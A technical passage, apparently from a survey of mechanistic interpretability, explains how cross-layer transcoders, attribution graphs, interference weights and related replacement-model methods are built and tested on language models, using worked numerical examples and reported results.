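The vector x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ holds the strengths of the features that read from it, and ŷ^ℓ is the reconstruction of the MLP output y^ℓ. JumpReLU is a ReLU with a threshold above zero. Each feature has one encoder but a separate decoder for every layer it writes to. Training minimises

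Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · aᵢ^ℓ)

where ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ is the combined length of a feature's decoders, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty on a strongly active feature hardly grows as the feature gets stronger. The penalty therefore works more like a count of active features than a sum of their strengths.

The researchers trained CLTs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

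The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" shows how a CLT shortens an explanation. With per-layer transcoders, one path ran through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The CLT replaced them all with features in layer 1. The shorter path is easier to read, but the per-layer version also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model works that way, the CLT hides part of the mechanism.

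### Running the model without its MLP layers

A replacement model replaces every MLP output in the original network with the CLT's reconstruction. This is a hard test of the CLT because an error in one layer changes the inputs to all later layers, and the CLT was not trained on inputs changed in this way.

For the 18-layer model, the replacement built with the largest CLT had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The prompts were short passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, with the books removed. Ameisen and colleagues kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This excluded very predictable tokens, which even a poor replacement would get right, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. It also excluded every token the original model got wrong, so the 50% figure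 doesn't measure whether the replacement makes the same mistakes. In Goodfire's replication on GPT-2 small, a CLT with about 590,000 features reached 59% token accuracy.

### Making the replacement exact for one prompt

A replacement that is wrong half the time on such prompts is an unreliable basis for explaining the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the number by which normalisation divides each vector, and the difference between every MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction of it. They then freeze the attention patterns and these numbers, and add the differences back as constants, called error terms.

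For example, if one entry of an MLP output is 5.0 and the CLT reconstructs it as 4.4, the error term for that entry is 0.6. The local replacement model matches every activation and output of the original on this prompt only because it includes these error terms. If someone changes an earlier feature and the CLT's value falls to 3.9, the error term stays at 0.6, so the local model gives 4.5. The CLT may respond to the change differently from the real layer, and a constant error term can't correct that.

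Golden's matrices were similarly exact for one input, but Golden also froze the activation functions inside the MLP layers. The local replacement model keeps only the nonlinearities of the CLT features, so these features can still switch on and off when something changes.

An attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each token, the error terms and the likeliest next tokens. The edge from a source s to a target feature t has the value

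A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation. The weight w(s→t) adds up every linear path from the source's decoders to the target's encoder, whether directly through the residual stream or through attention heads with frozen patterns. The edges entering a feature add up to its pre-activation.

### What an edge predicts

The difference between a pre-activation and an output matters as soon as someone uses a graph to predict an intervention. Suppose a transcoder feature for cars has a ReLU, a constant of −0.3 and two active inputs. A window feature has activation 2.0 and weight 0.8, and a chimney feature has activation 1.5 and weight −0.4. The car feature's output is

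ReLU(0.8 × 2.0 − 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.3) = ReLU(1.6 − 0.6 − 0.3) = 0.7

The window edge is 1.6 and the chimney edge is −0.6. Removing the window feature leaves a pre-activation of −0.9, so the gate closes and the output falls from 0.7 to 0, less than half the drop of 1.6 we would expect from the edge. Halving the window feature also closes the gate, since 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.1. Removing the chimney feature raises the output to 1.3, an increase of 0.6, which matches the size of its edge because the gate stays open.

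An edge therefore records exactly what went into a pre-activation on one prompt. It predicts the effect of a change only while the target's gate stays in the same state.

### Tracing an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group. Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right position of an acronym. These then activate features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Other features indicate that the text is partway through an acronym and that the N is already there.

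The full graph is far too large to read. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node to add up to 1. In the car example, leaving the constant aside, windows would get 1.6/2.2, or 73%, and chimneys 27%. The strength of a longer path is the product of the shares along it. If A is the matrix of all these shares, the total influence of each node on every other node, over paths of any length, is

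B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. Pruning uses absolute values, so a feature that strongly suppresses the answer counts as much as one that strongly promotes it.

Pruned graphs can still contain hundreds of nodes, so the researchers simplify them further by hand. For example, three features were active on "Digital", responding to the word in different letter cases and contexts. The researchers merged them into one group because only the word's first letter, D, mattered here. The diagram with three paths is therefore a handmade summary of a pruned graph of an approximate model.

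### Testing the graphs by changing features

A graph describes the local replacement model, so checking it requires experiments on the original model. In the acronym example, the researchers set all the features in a group to the negative of their usual values and recorded the effects later in the model. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA".

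These results are weaker evidence for the graph than they may appear. The researchers add a feature's decoder vectors to the original model and keep the model's attention patterns frozen, so the features that receive those vectors directly are almost certain to respond as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this, and regard effects that pass through an intermediate feature as the real test. They also chose, for each group, the range of layers where suppression changed the output most, and they had to push some groups well beyond the negative of their usual values before the output changed much.

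Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested an intermediate step more directly in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They used per-layer transcoders on Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. The graphs contained features for the coming noun, which activated features that promote the right article. When a model had succeeded, setting the noun features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases where the model had failed, while doing the same to random features didn't help.

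They then repeated the changes with all other features frozen, so that the noun features could affect the output only directly. The effects were much weaker, which is good evidence that the influence runs through intermediate features. The changes had almost no effect when the right article was "a", the more common article, so the graphs helped explain the harder cases but not the easy ones.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured faithfulness more broadly in the 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in a graph and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs were fairly good at ordering effects by size, which is easier than predicting the sizes themselves.

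In a stricter test, they made the same change to the local replacement model and the original, then compared their responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of 37 degrees) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded across layers. The responses differed much more in size than in direction, and larger CLTs did somewhat worse. The researchers suspect that frozen normalisation is part of the cause, because the original model rescales its vectors after a change and the local model does not.

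There are similar reasons for caution about replacing individual layers. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the Jacobian of an MLP layer, which describes how its outputs respond to small changes in its inputs, with that of its transcoder. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity was only about 0.3, and nearly all of it came from transcoder features that closely copy single neurons. They also built another replacement by keeping only a layer's most active neurons and applying a trained linear map to their output. It reconstructed the layer's output less accurately than transcoders did but changed the model's predictions less. Transcoders must therefore use some of their capacity for details that have little effect on what the model does.

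Shabalin and Piotrowski also report early evidence against cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). In two open CLTs, the more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the original model. Together with their other results, they take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections do not reflect the original computation.

Goodfire compared a CLT with a mechanism that researchers had already worked out. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the given one and suppress years before it. The CLT's most influential feature mostly promoted years above 60, with no clear dependence on the year in the prompt, so it would promote 62 even when the given year was 90. Another feature affected the output only when the given year was between 06 and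 14. The CLT may have divided a general comparison into many narrow cases, much as Haiku's CLT divided addition into table entries. The passages that most strongly activated the feature promoting years above 60 did suggest a comparison of numbers, but its measured effects did not. Goodfire could not explain this disagreement, but suggested that it may be partly because the measurement isolates a single feature, while in the full model all the features interact.

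### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs include only active features, so they omit features that something else has switched off. If the chimney feature above had an activation of 4.0 instead of 1.5, the car feature's pre-activation would be 1.6 − 1.6 − 0.3 = −0.3, and the car feature would disappear from the graph, along with any sign that the chimney feature had suppressed it.

Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and that features for familiar people suppress them. Explaining why the model invents an answer requires knowing why the features that promote declining were off. They found the mechanism by pairing prompts about known entities, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about unknown ones, such as "Michael Batkin", and studying the features active in at least one prompt of each pair. Checking every inactive feature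 this way is impractical when there are tens of millions.

Because attention patterns are frozen, the graphs also don't show why the model attended to a particular word. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the next word, "Sally", comes from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on the correct option, but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that happened through attention. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, possibly because its role was to shape the attention patterns.

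Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops when it reaches them. One prompt used scrambled capitals and letters to request malware, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so it was impossible to trace where the refusal came from. The prompt was unlike most of the CLT's training data, but unusual prompts are often the ones people most want to explain.

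Even a graph with no gaps would cover only one prompt, and graphs for similar prompts may share few features. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active in all of them, although each prompt had features that promoted the word. The weights between transcoder features are the same for every prompt, but many of the largest connect features that are never active together.

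### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

Describing addition by a table of special cases is accurate in a sense, but it is a long description of what may be a simple operation. In 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, proposed a replacement layer whose basic unit is a matrix instead of a direction. They call it a MOLT:

f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

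Each transform t has a gate, φ(e_t · x − b_t), which is zero on most inputs. When the gate is on, the transform multiplies the input by the matrix U_tV_t and adds the result to the output. A transcoder feature always writes along the same direction, whereas the direction a transform writes along depends on the input. In principle, one transform could turn the features for many countries into the features for their capitals. A transcoder might need a separate feature for each country to do this.

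This resembles the earlier description of a ReLU layer in terms of linear regions, where every combination of gates has its own matrix W₂GW₁. A MOLT builds the matrix for an input by adding a few learned matrices, each with a single gate that researchers can study separately. As with transcoders, the nonlinearity remains in the gates.

Lindsey and colleagues limited the number of parameters by giving each matrix a low rank. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions it can respond to. Their best mixtures had ranks from 32 to 512, with many more low-rank transforms than high-rank ones. Rank also helps explain why transcoders have poor Jacobians. If 60 transcoder features are active, the transcoder can respond to small changes in at most 60 independent directions, while the original layer may respond in thousands. A few active transforms can together respond to changes in hundreds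 of directions.

With the same number of active units, the smallest mixtures had lower error in the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. Matching the number of active units favours the mixtures, because a matrix of rank 512 is much more to interpret than a single feature. The evidence on faithfulness is more convincing. In the 18-layer model, the mixtures' Jacobians matched the original layer's substantially better than the transcoders' did. The transcoders' match got worse as they grew, while the mixtures' match stayed more stable.

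The conditions that switch transforms on were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. One transform was active on full stops and another on Spanish text. It was harder to work out what a transform does once it is on. Lindsey and colleagues trained SAEs before and after the layer and looked for the pairs of features that each transform connected most strongly, but the results were difficult to interpret. Attribution graphs with transforms marked on the edges worked better, though some of the transforms seemed redundant. In one case, a "France" transform carried the connection from a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. Lindsey and colleagues presented the method as unfinished.

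### Replacement models in 2026

Cross-layer transcoders have continued to improve. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Their method keeps exactly 360 features active on each token and learns during training how to divide them among the layers. The middle layers are the hardest to reconstruct, and layer 16 received an average of 14 active features, while the last layer received fewer than one. The best version left 27.07% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 32.17% for a JumpReLU version, which used more active features (452).

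They also scored the attribution graphs on 100 prompts, using two measures that Ameisen and colleagues introduced. The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error terms. The replacement score is the share of all influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt through features alone.

| CLT for Qwen3-8B | Active features per token | Completeness | Replacement |
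|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| Ten features in every layer | 360 | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| Flexible division among layers | 360 | 0.902 | 0.617 |

The replacement scores are much lower because errors accumulate along a path. If a tenth of the influence at each step comes from error terms, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence along a five-step path is free of them. Even in the best version, 38% of the influence on the output began in error terms. Neither score measures faithfulness, because both describe the graph and involve no experiment on the original model.

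Making CLTs bigger reduces their error slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features reduced it by about 9%. If the first trend continued well beyond the range they tested, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features.

In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a transcoder version of the smallest Qwen3 model chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time, compared with 50% for the 18-layer model's replacement. The gap doesn't measure progress, because the 2026 study used prompts from its own memory tasks, while Ameisen and colleagues had removed easy predictions from their prompt set.

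Researchers have also replaced layers in other kinds of network. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports swapping all 32 MLPs of an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell], for transcoders without error terms. The new images kept the originals' composition, object placement and style, and differed mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses sparse replacements for attention layers as well as MLPs. The average error was less than 30% of the size of the output in every layer, although the attention replacements explained less of the variance in the middle of the network.

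Bushnaq and colleagues describe a way to check whether such replacements compute what the original layers compute, by comparing three conditions: replacing a single MLP layer, replacing all of them but giving each the input it would have had in the original model, and replacing all of them and letting errors pass from layer to layer. A replacement that exactly reproduced each layer's computation would do about equally well in all three. In their main comparison, both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders did worse at equal sparsity than a method that splits up the model's weights. Part of that gap may come from training, because the transcoders were trained to match each layer's output and the other method to match the model's final predictions.

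## Reading connections between features that hold for every input

To work out how a network will handle a prompt that nobody has traced, we need connections that stay the same for every input, such as the virtual weights between transcoder features. Even a large collection of attribution graphs isn't enough for this.

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the virtual weight from a feature s to a later feature t adds up everything that s has written by the time t reads the residual stream:

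V_st = (Σ_ℓ dec_s^ℓ) · enc_t, summed over the layers ℓ from that of s up to the one before t

This covers only the direct route, and leaves out any influence through other features or attention heads.

Ameisen and colleagues examined the direct connections of a feature that promotes the names of games in their 18-layer model. Some of its largest virtual weights made sense, such as those to another game-name feature and to a feature for the sport of ultimate frisbee. But many of the others connected it to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. Badly chosen features could cause this, but large weights between unrelated features can also arise when every feature is perfect.

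### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose that a residual stream with two dimensions stores three features, along directions 120 degrees apart:

window = (1, 0)
wheel = (−1/2, √3/2)
fur = (−1/2, −√3/2)

A later car feature should receive windows and wheels with weight 1 each, and ignore fur. It reads the stream along a single direction. A weight of 1 from windows requires the first coordinate of that direction to be 1, and a weight of 1 from wheels then requires the second to be √3. This settles the weight from fur too:

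(1, √3) · (−1/2, −√3/2) = −1/2 − 3/2 = −2

The three feature directions add up to zero, so the three weights into any later feature must also add up to zero. If the two useful weights are each 1, the weight from the fur feature must be −2, which is useless but larger in magnitude than either of them. Someone who ranked the connections by magnitude would wrongly conclude that the car feature mainly detects the absence of fur.

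This does little harm as long as fur rarely appears with windows or wheels. When fur appears alone, the car feature's pre-activation is −2, and ReLU turns this into 0, the correct answer. But if a dog is sitting in a car, the contributions add up to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and the network fails to detect the car.

When two layers have features in superposition, the weights between those features are in superposition as well. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call this weight superposition in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. The resulting connections that don't help the network are called interference weights. Shi and colleagues describe the virtual weight between two features as a mix of the intended connection and a contribution from every other feature whose direction overlaps with theirs.

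Calculating the −2 didn't involve ReLU, so the weight would be the same with any other activation function, or with none. ReLU encourages superposition by removing errors like this one, but once features overlap, they interfere along the linear path between them.

### Reweighting by joint activity

If fur and cars never occur together, data on which features are active at the same time can expose the weight from fur as irrelevant. Ameisen and colleagues used such data to compute a connection's expected residual attribution (ERA), a measure that Dunefsky and colleagues had also used:

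ERA = V_st × E[a_s · 1(a_t > 0)]

Here E is the average over a large body of text, a_s and a_t are the strengths of the source and target features, and 1(a_t > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Suppose the windows feature has strength 1 in a tenth of all inputs and is inactive in the rest, and the car feature is active in half of that tenth. The connection from windows has an ERA of 1 × 0.05 = 0.05. If the car feature is never active when fur is present, the connection from fur has an ERA of −2 × 0 = 0.

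Weak activations often have several meanings, so Ameisen and colleagues also used a version that gives more weight to inputs where the target is strongly active. They called it target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA = V_st × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

Ranking the game-name feature's connections by TWERA kept the two sensible ones and removed many of the unrelated ones.

To see how common unused connections are, the researchers took 1,000 features and checked which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Most of the smallest weights connected pairs that were never active together. More surprisingly, a significant proportion of the largest positive weights, above the 99.9999th percentile, also connected such pairs. This suggests interference but doesn't prove it, since some of these pairs might be active together in text outside the sample.

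Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tested a similar reweighting on CLTs for three image models. They multiplied each virtual weight by how often its two features were active together. For each of 50 image classes, they found the ten earlier features with the strongest connections, fixed these at their average values, and measured how often the model still recognised the class.

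| Model | Accuracy with no change | Ten random features fixed | Ten chosen by virtual weight | Ten chosen by joint activity | Ten chosen by the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The product found more important features than either of its factors in all three models, so the virtual weights contain information that joint activity lacks. But the experiment changed whole features, which affect the model through many connections at once, so it doesn't show that the individual connections are right.

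Reweighting has a serious flaw when one feature suppresses another. If a feature always switches its target off, the two are never active together, so the connection's ERA and TWERA are both zero, just as they are for the useless weight from fur. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the features for familiar people suppress the features for declining to answer. Discarding every connection with a low TWERA could therefore remove the ones that explain why the model answers a question.

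TWERA can also change the ranking too much. Ameisen and colleagues found that many connections with extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA values, because the activity statistics influenced those values more than the weights did. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that TWERA values depend on the dataset used to collect the statistics. A reweighted connection describes typical behaviour on that dataset, so it is not quite a fixed connection that holds for every input.

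### Connections for addition

Ameisen and colleagues also avoided much of the interference without reweighting, by keeping only the features relevant to a narrow task. They ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and kept the features that were active on at least ten of them. In the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 of the 10 million features.

Most of the remaining connections made sense. Features that detect one of the two numbers connect to the table-like features described earlier, such as the one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which in turn connect to features for properties of the sum. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from those for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Other features estimate the approximate size of the sum, which determines the answer when combined with the last digit.

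An experiment on the prompt for 36 + 59 supports this division. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit changed, but the features for approximate size kept the answer in the nineties.

Addition is an unusually easy case because researchers can test each feature on every possible problem. Even so, they had wrongly concluded from examples of ordinary text that the 6 + 9 feature detects sums ending in 5. Outside arithmetic, they found that features for harmful requests receive input from features for specific kinds of harm, but most of the fixed connections were difficult to understand.

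### A toy model with known connections

Nobody knows which connections a large language model needs, so it's hard to tell how well a method like TWERA separates them from interference. Olah, Turner and Conerly therefore studied small networks in which they did know. They started with the network from *Toy Models of Superposition* that compresses and recovers a list of features x:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

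The virtual weights between the features are the entries of U = WᵀW. Since the network should return every feature unchanged, each feature needs a connection to its own copy and to nothing else. The researchers trained two networks from different random starts, each with 100 features, present 2% of the time, and 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Olah and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when comparing two language models.

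In this network the useful weights are large, so a size threshold could identify most of them. To produce a harder case, the researchers replaced simple copying with a known set of connections A:

y = ReLU(Ax − 0.1)

In one experiment, 128 features were put into 16 dimensions. The features formed eight blocks of 16, and about a tenth of the possible connections within each block were present, with random strengths between 0 and 1, so only about 200 of the 16,384 virtual weights were true connections. Many interference weights were as large as the weaker true connections, so no size threshold could separate the two groups. The same overlap had already been found in a language model, in the connections of a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits.

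### Two definitions of interference

Olah and colleagues define interference weights in two ways. In the first, interference is the difference between the virtual weights and the ideal weights the network would have if it didn't need to compress its features. In the second, a virtual weight counts as interference if removing only that weight lowers the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, or leaves it unchanged.

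These definitions can disagree. If compression has shrunk a connection from 1 to 0.8, comparing it with the ideal weights gives −0.2 of interference, while the whole connection is useful under the loss definition. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes how overlapping directions can make two features easier to recover when they often occur together, because the presence of one is evidence for the other. A connection can therefore lower the loss even though it exists only because the features share dimensions.

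Compression may not simply add the ideal weights together, which would make them harder to recover. Suppose a network has to double each of two features, and stores them in a single dimension as +1 and −1. A single weight of 2 doubles both. Adding a separate weight of 2 for each feature would give 4, which would quadruple them. Olah and colleagues suggest that some weights may combine more like a maximum than a sum.

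Interference weights are also a real part of the network's computation. A description that leaves out the weight from fur is easier to read, but it wrongly predicts that the network will recognise the car with a dog in it. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that such weights are one cause of adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a network. They think researchers can probably ignore interference when studying a model's alignment, but they are not fully convinced.

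### Cheap tests and a learned ranking

Both definitions take too much computation to apply to every connection in a large model. The 30 million features of Haiku's largest CLT form about 450 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues therefore used the toy network to test four measures that need less computation, with the loss definition as the standard: a weight's size, its ERA, its TWERA, and how often its two features were active together. The results were much more promising when measured by how much of the benefit to the loss was retained than by how many useful weights were found, because losing many slightly useful connections matters less than losing a few important ones.

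*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) did much better on a replication of this toy network by training a ranking of its weights. At each training step, the method picks at random how many weights to keep, suppresses those ranked lower, and adjusts the ranking to reduce the loss. Unlike removing one weight at a time, this accounts for how weights interact when many are missing. The network had a lower loss with only its highest-ranked weights than with all of them, so the interference had been making it less accurate. But the method learns a score for every weight, which would not be practical for 450 trillion pairs.

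### A language model with every connection written out

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a trained transformer small enough to expand completely. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 1,024 ReLU neurons, and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Its vocabulary contains 4,096 tokens, and its context window is 1,024 tokens long. The model has no normalisation, so every path between two nonlinearities is a fixed product of matrices.

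The researchers replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They treated each token and each position in the text as a separate input, which gave 5,120 inputs. They then computed the virtual weights for six kinds of connection.

| Connection | Number of pairs | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to predicted token, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Input to predicted token, through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
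| Input to transcoder feature, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Input to transcoder feature, through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Transcoder feature to predicted token | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Input to input, setting the attention patterns | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

The original model has about 2.9 million parameters, and the expanded one has about 331 million virtual weights. With the transcoder's errors added back, the two produce exactly the same outputs.

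The direct connections from tokens to predictions show why interference doesn't depend on ReLU. They form a 4,096 by 4,096 table with 16.8 million entries, all determined by two matrices that hold only 2.1 million numbers in total, so training can't adjust each entry separately. This path has no activation function, and the table needs no SAE or transcoder to define its features, so neither a ReLU nor badly chosen features can cause an odd entry.

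One such entry affects how the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although the direct path ranks "Mrs" first, attention ranks "ely" first, and the MLP layer ranks "ATION" first. "E" wins because all three paths give it a fairly high score. In the table of direct connections, the largest weight from "IN" goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the output, it makes the prediction worse.

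### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predicted probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that feeds directly into the score of one token, it is approximately

½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

where s is the strength of the source and p is the probability that the model gives to the token. A large weight can have almost no effect if other paths make its token very unlikely. For example, if s is always 1, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000045. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, almost 18,000 times as much.

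Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative value. If a weight contributes sw to the score of a token with probability p, removing it changes the loss by

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw)))

plus sw if that token is the correct one. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is positive, so the logarithm is always negative. Since "utions" is never the correct token after "IN", the sw is never added, and removing the weight always lowers the loss. But when p is tiny, the improvement is tiny too, which gives training little reason to correct the weight.

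Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness produces a much more sensible list. "T" comes first and "E" second, and the other top entries are also upper-case continuations. "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the leading entries.

Large virtual weights are sometimes informative. For a feature active on Chinese text, the largest weights correctly promote pieces of Chinese characters, and sorting by effectiveness barely changes the list. But for a feature active on the ends of French and other European words, the largest weights connect to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting moves these down but leaves some harmful weights near the top, among the helpful ones.

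Effectiveness also helped with a case of suppression. One transcoder feature is active mainly on line breaks in blocks of computer code. A token's position in the text has little net effect on this feature, even though the feature's largest positive weights come from positions. Positions also affect it through attention, and this effect nearly cancels the one from those weights, so their sum is roughly constant.

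The most effective weights into this feature were negative weights from spaces and similar tokens. In code, these tokens receive about as much input through attention as line breaks do, and the negative weights stop them from strongly activating the feature. ERA and TWERA would tend to miss this effect because they count only inputs on which the target is active. Turner and colleagues instead calculated whether removing each weight would switch the feature on or off.

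### Why filtering left too many weights

To see whether they could use effectiveness to produce a short description of the whole model, Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective. They measured the loss in nats, where an increase of 0.01 means the model gives the correct token about 1% less probability on average.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
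|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

The model's loss before pruning was 3.38. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage. Even with 85% of the virtual weights removed, about 50 million remain, 17 times the original model's parameter count. When the researchers kept only about 1% of the virtual weights, close to that parameter count, the model performed far worse.

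A better measure of importance might not shorten the description much. Turner and colleagues estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights, averaging over a billion tokens for each. About 48% of the estimates were positive. Tens of percent of the weights had positive estimates that were statistically distinguishable from zero, which implies tens of millions of helpful weights in the whole model. The total harm from the harmful weights in the sample was about a thirteenth of the total benefit from the helpful ones. Interference makes individual connections confusing, but it doesn't account for most of the description's length.

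The researchers estimate that 2.43% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. The smaller share would be about 8 million weights, still nearly three times the size of the original model. The 2.43% figure is rough because it is based on fewer than 200 weights in the sample. It also comes from adding up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so removing all the others together could do more damage than this sum.

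Turner and colleagues conclude that the description needs better units than individual tokens and the transcoder's features. They suggest, for example, that the model may group tokens by language or part of speech. If each of 1,000 French tokens makes all 1,000 more likely to come next, describing this with connections between tokens takes a million weights. All of these weights may be helpful, so no filter should remove them. With a single variable for "French", the same description takes 1,000 connections into the variable and 1,000 out of it.

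Nobody has found such a basis for this model. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some of their transcoder's features have several meanings, and that the attention heads probably do too. They propose judging new candidates by their effectiveness and helpfulness, since a good basis should let researchers discard the vast majority of weights.

### Training unwanted connections away

Another approach is to prevent unwanted connections during training instead of filtering them out afterwards. An early-stage project in 2025 did this with sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders. The researcher multiplied each virtual weight by a learned value of 0 or 1, and penalised the number of 1s. Each feature could then depend only on a limited set of earlier features, which was the same for every input. The method of Farnik and colleagues is less strict, because it penalises large slopes but lets the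 connections that have them vary from token to token.

Unlike TWERA, this approach doesn't automatically discard suppression, because learned connections can also be negative. To keep the transcoders close to the original model, the researcher trained them in two modes at once. In the ordinary mode, they took the original model's activations as input. In the sparse mode, each feature received input only through its permitted connections. An extra loss term kept the two modes in agreement, because a sparse model trained alone could learn to produce the same activations by a different method. Sparse autoencoders replaced the attention layers' outputs, but the attention patterns still came from the original model.

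The researcher tested the method on Pythia-70M, which has six layers. Allowing more connections reduced the reconstruction error, but the error stayed high even with every connection allowed, partly because errors accumulated from layer to layer. Many features also stopped activating during training. Ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had a similar problem, so sparse connections were not the main cause.

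In the version the researcher examined by hand, a typical feature had about 100 incoming connections. A feature active on capitalised words after "of" had 169. Many features and connections looked interpretable, but the researcher doubted that they gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary sparse autoencoders, though they had not compared the two. The researcher expected a clear benefit only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature.

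The choice of features may make so few connections impossible. If the dictionary has separate features for elephants, lizards, cats and so on, a later feature that depends on whether the text mentions an animal needs a connection from each of them. A single animal feature would replace hundreds of connections with one. But the network may use the specific features elsewhere, and a dictionary with both "animal" and "elephant" would tend to count the same part of the activation twice.

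## Networks designed to be easier to write in features

The methods described so far start from an already trained network. Researchers can also choose a different architecture before training, so that the network is easier to rewrite in terms of features. One design replaces ReLU with multiplication, which makes features interact only in pairs. Another keeps the nonlinearity but sets most of the weights to zero, so each neuron combines only a few inputs.

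### Replacing the gate with a product

A bilinear layer applies two matrices to the same input and multiplies the results number by number:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

The symbol ⊙ stands for elementwise multiplication. A third matrix, P, then combines the products into the layer's output. The formula is the same as SwiGLU's, but without the function z·sigmoid(z).

Product number a is one weighted sum of the inputs times another. Multiplying out the brackets gives

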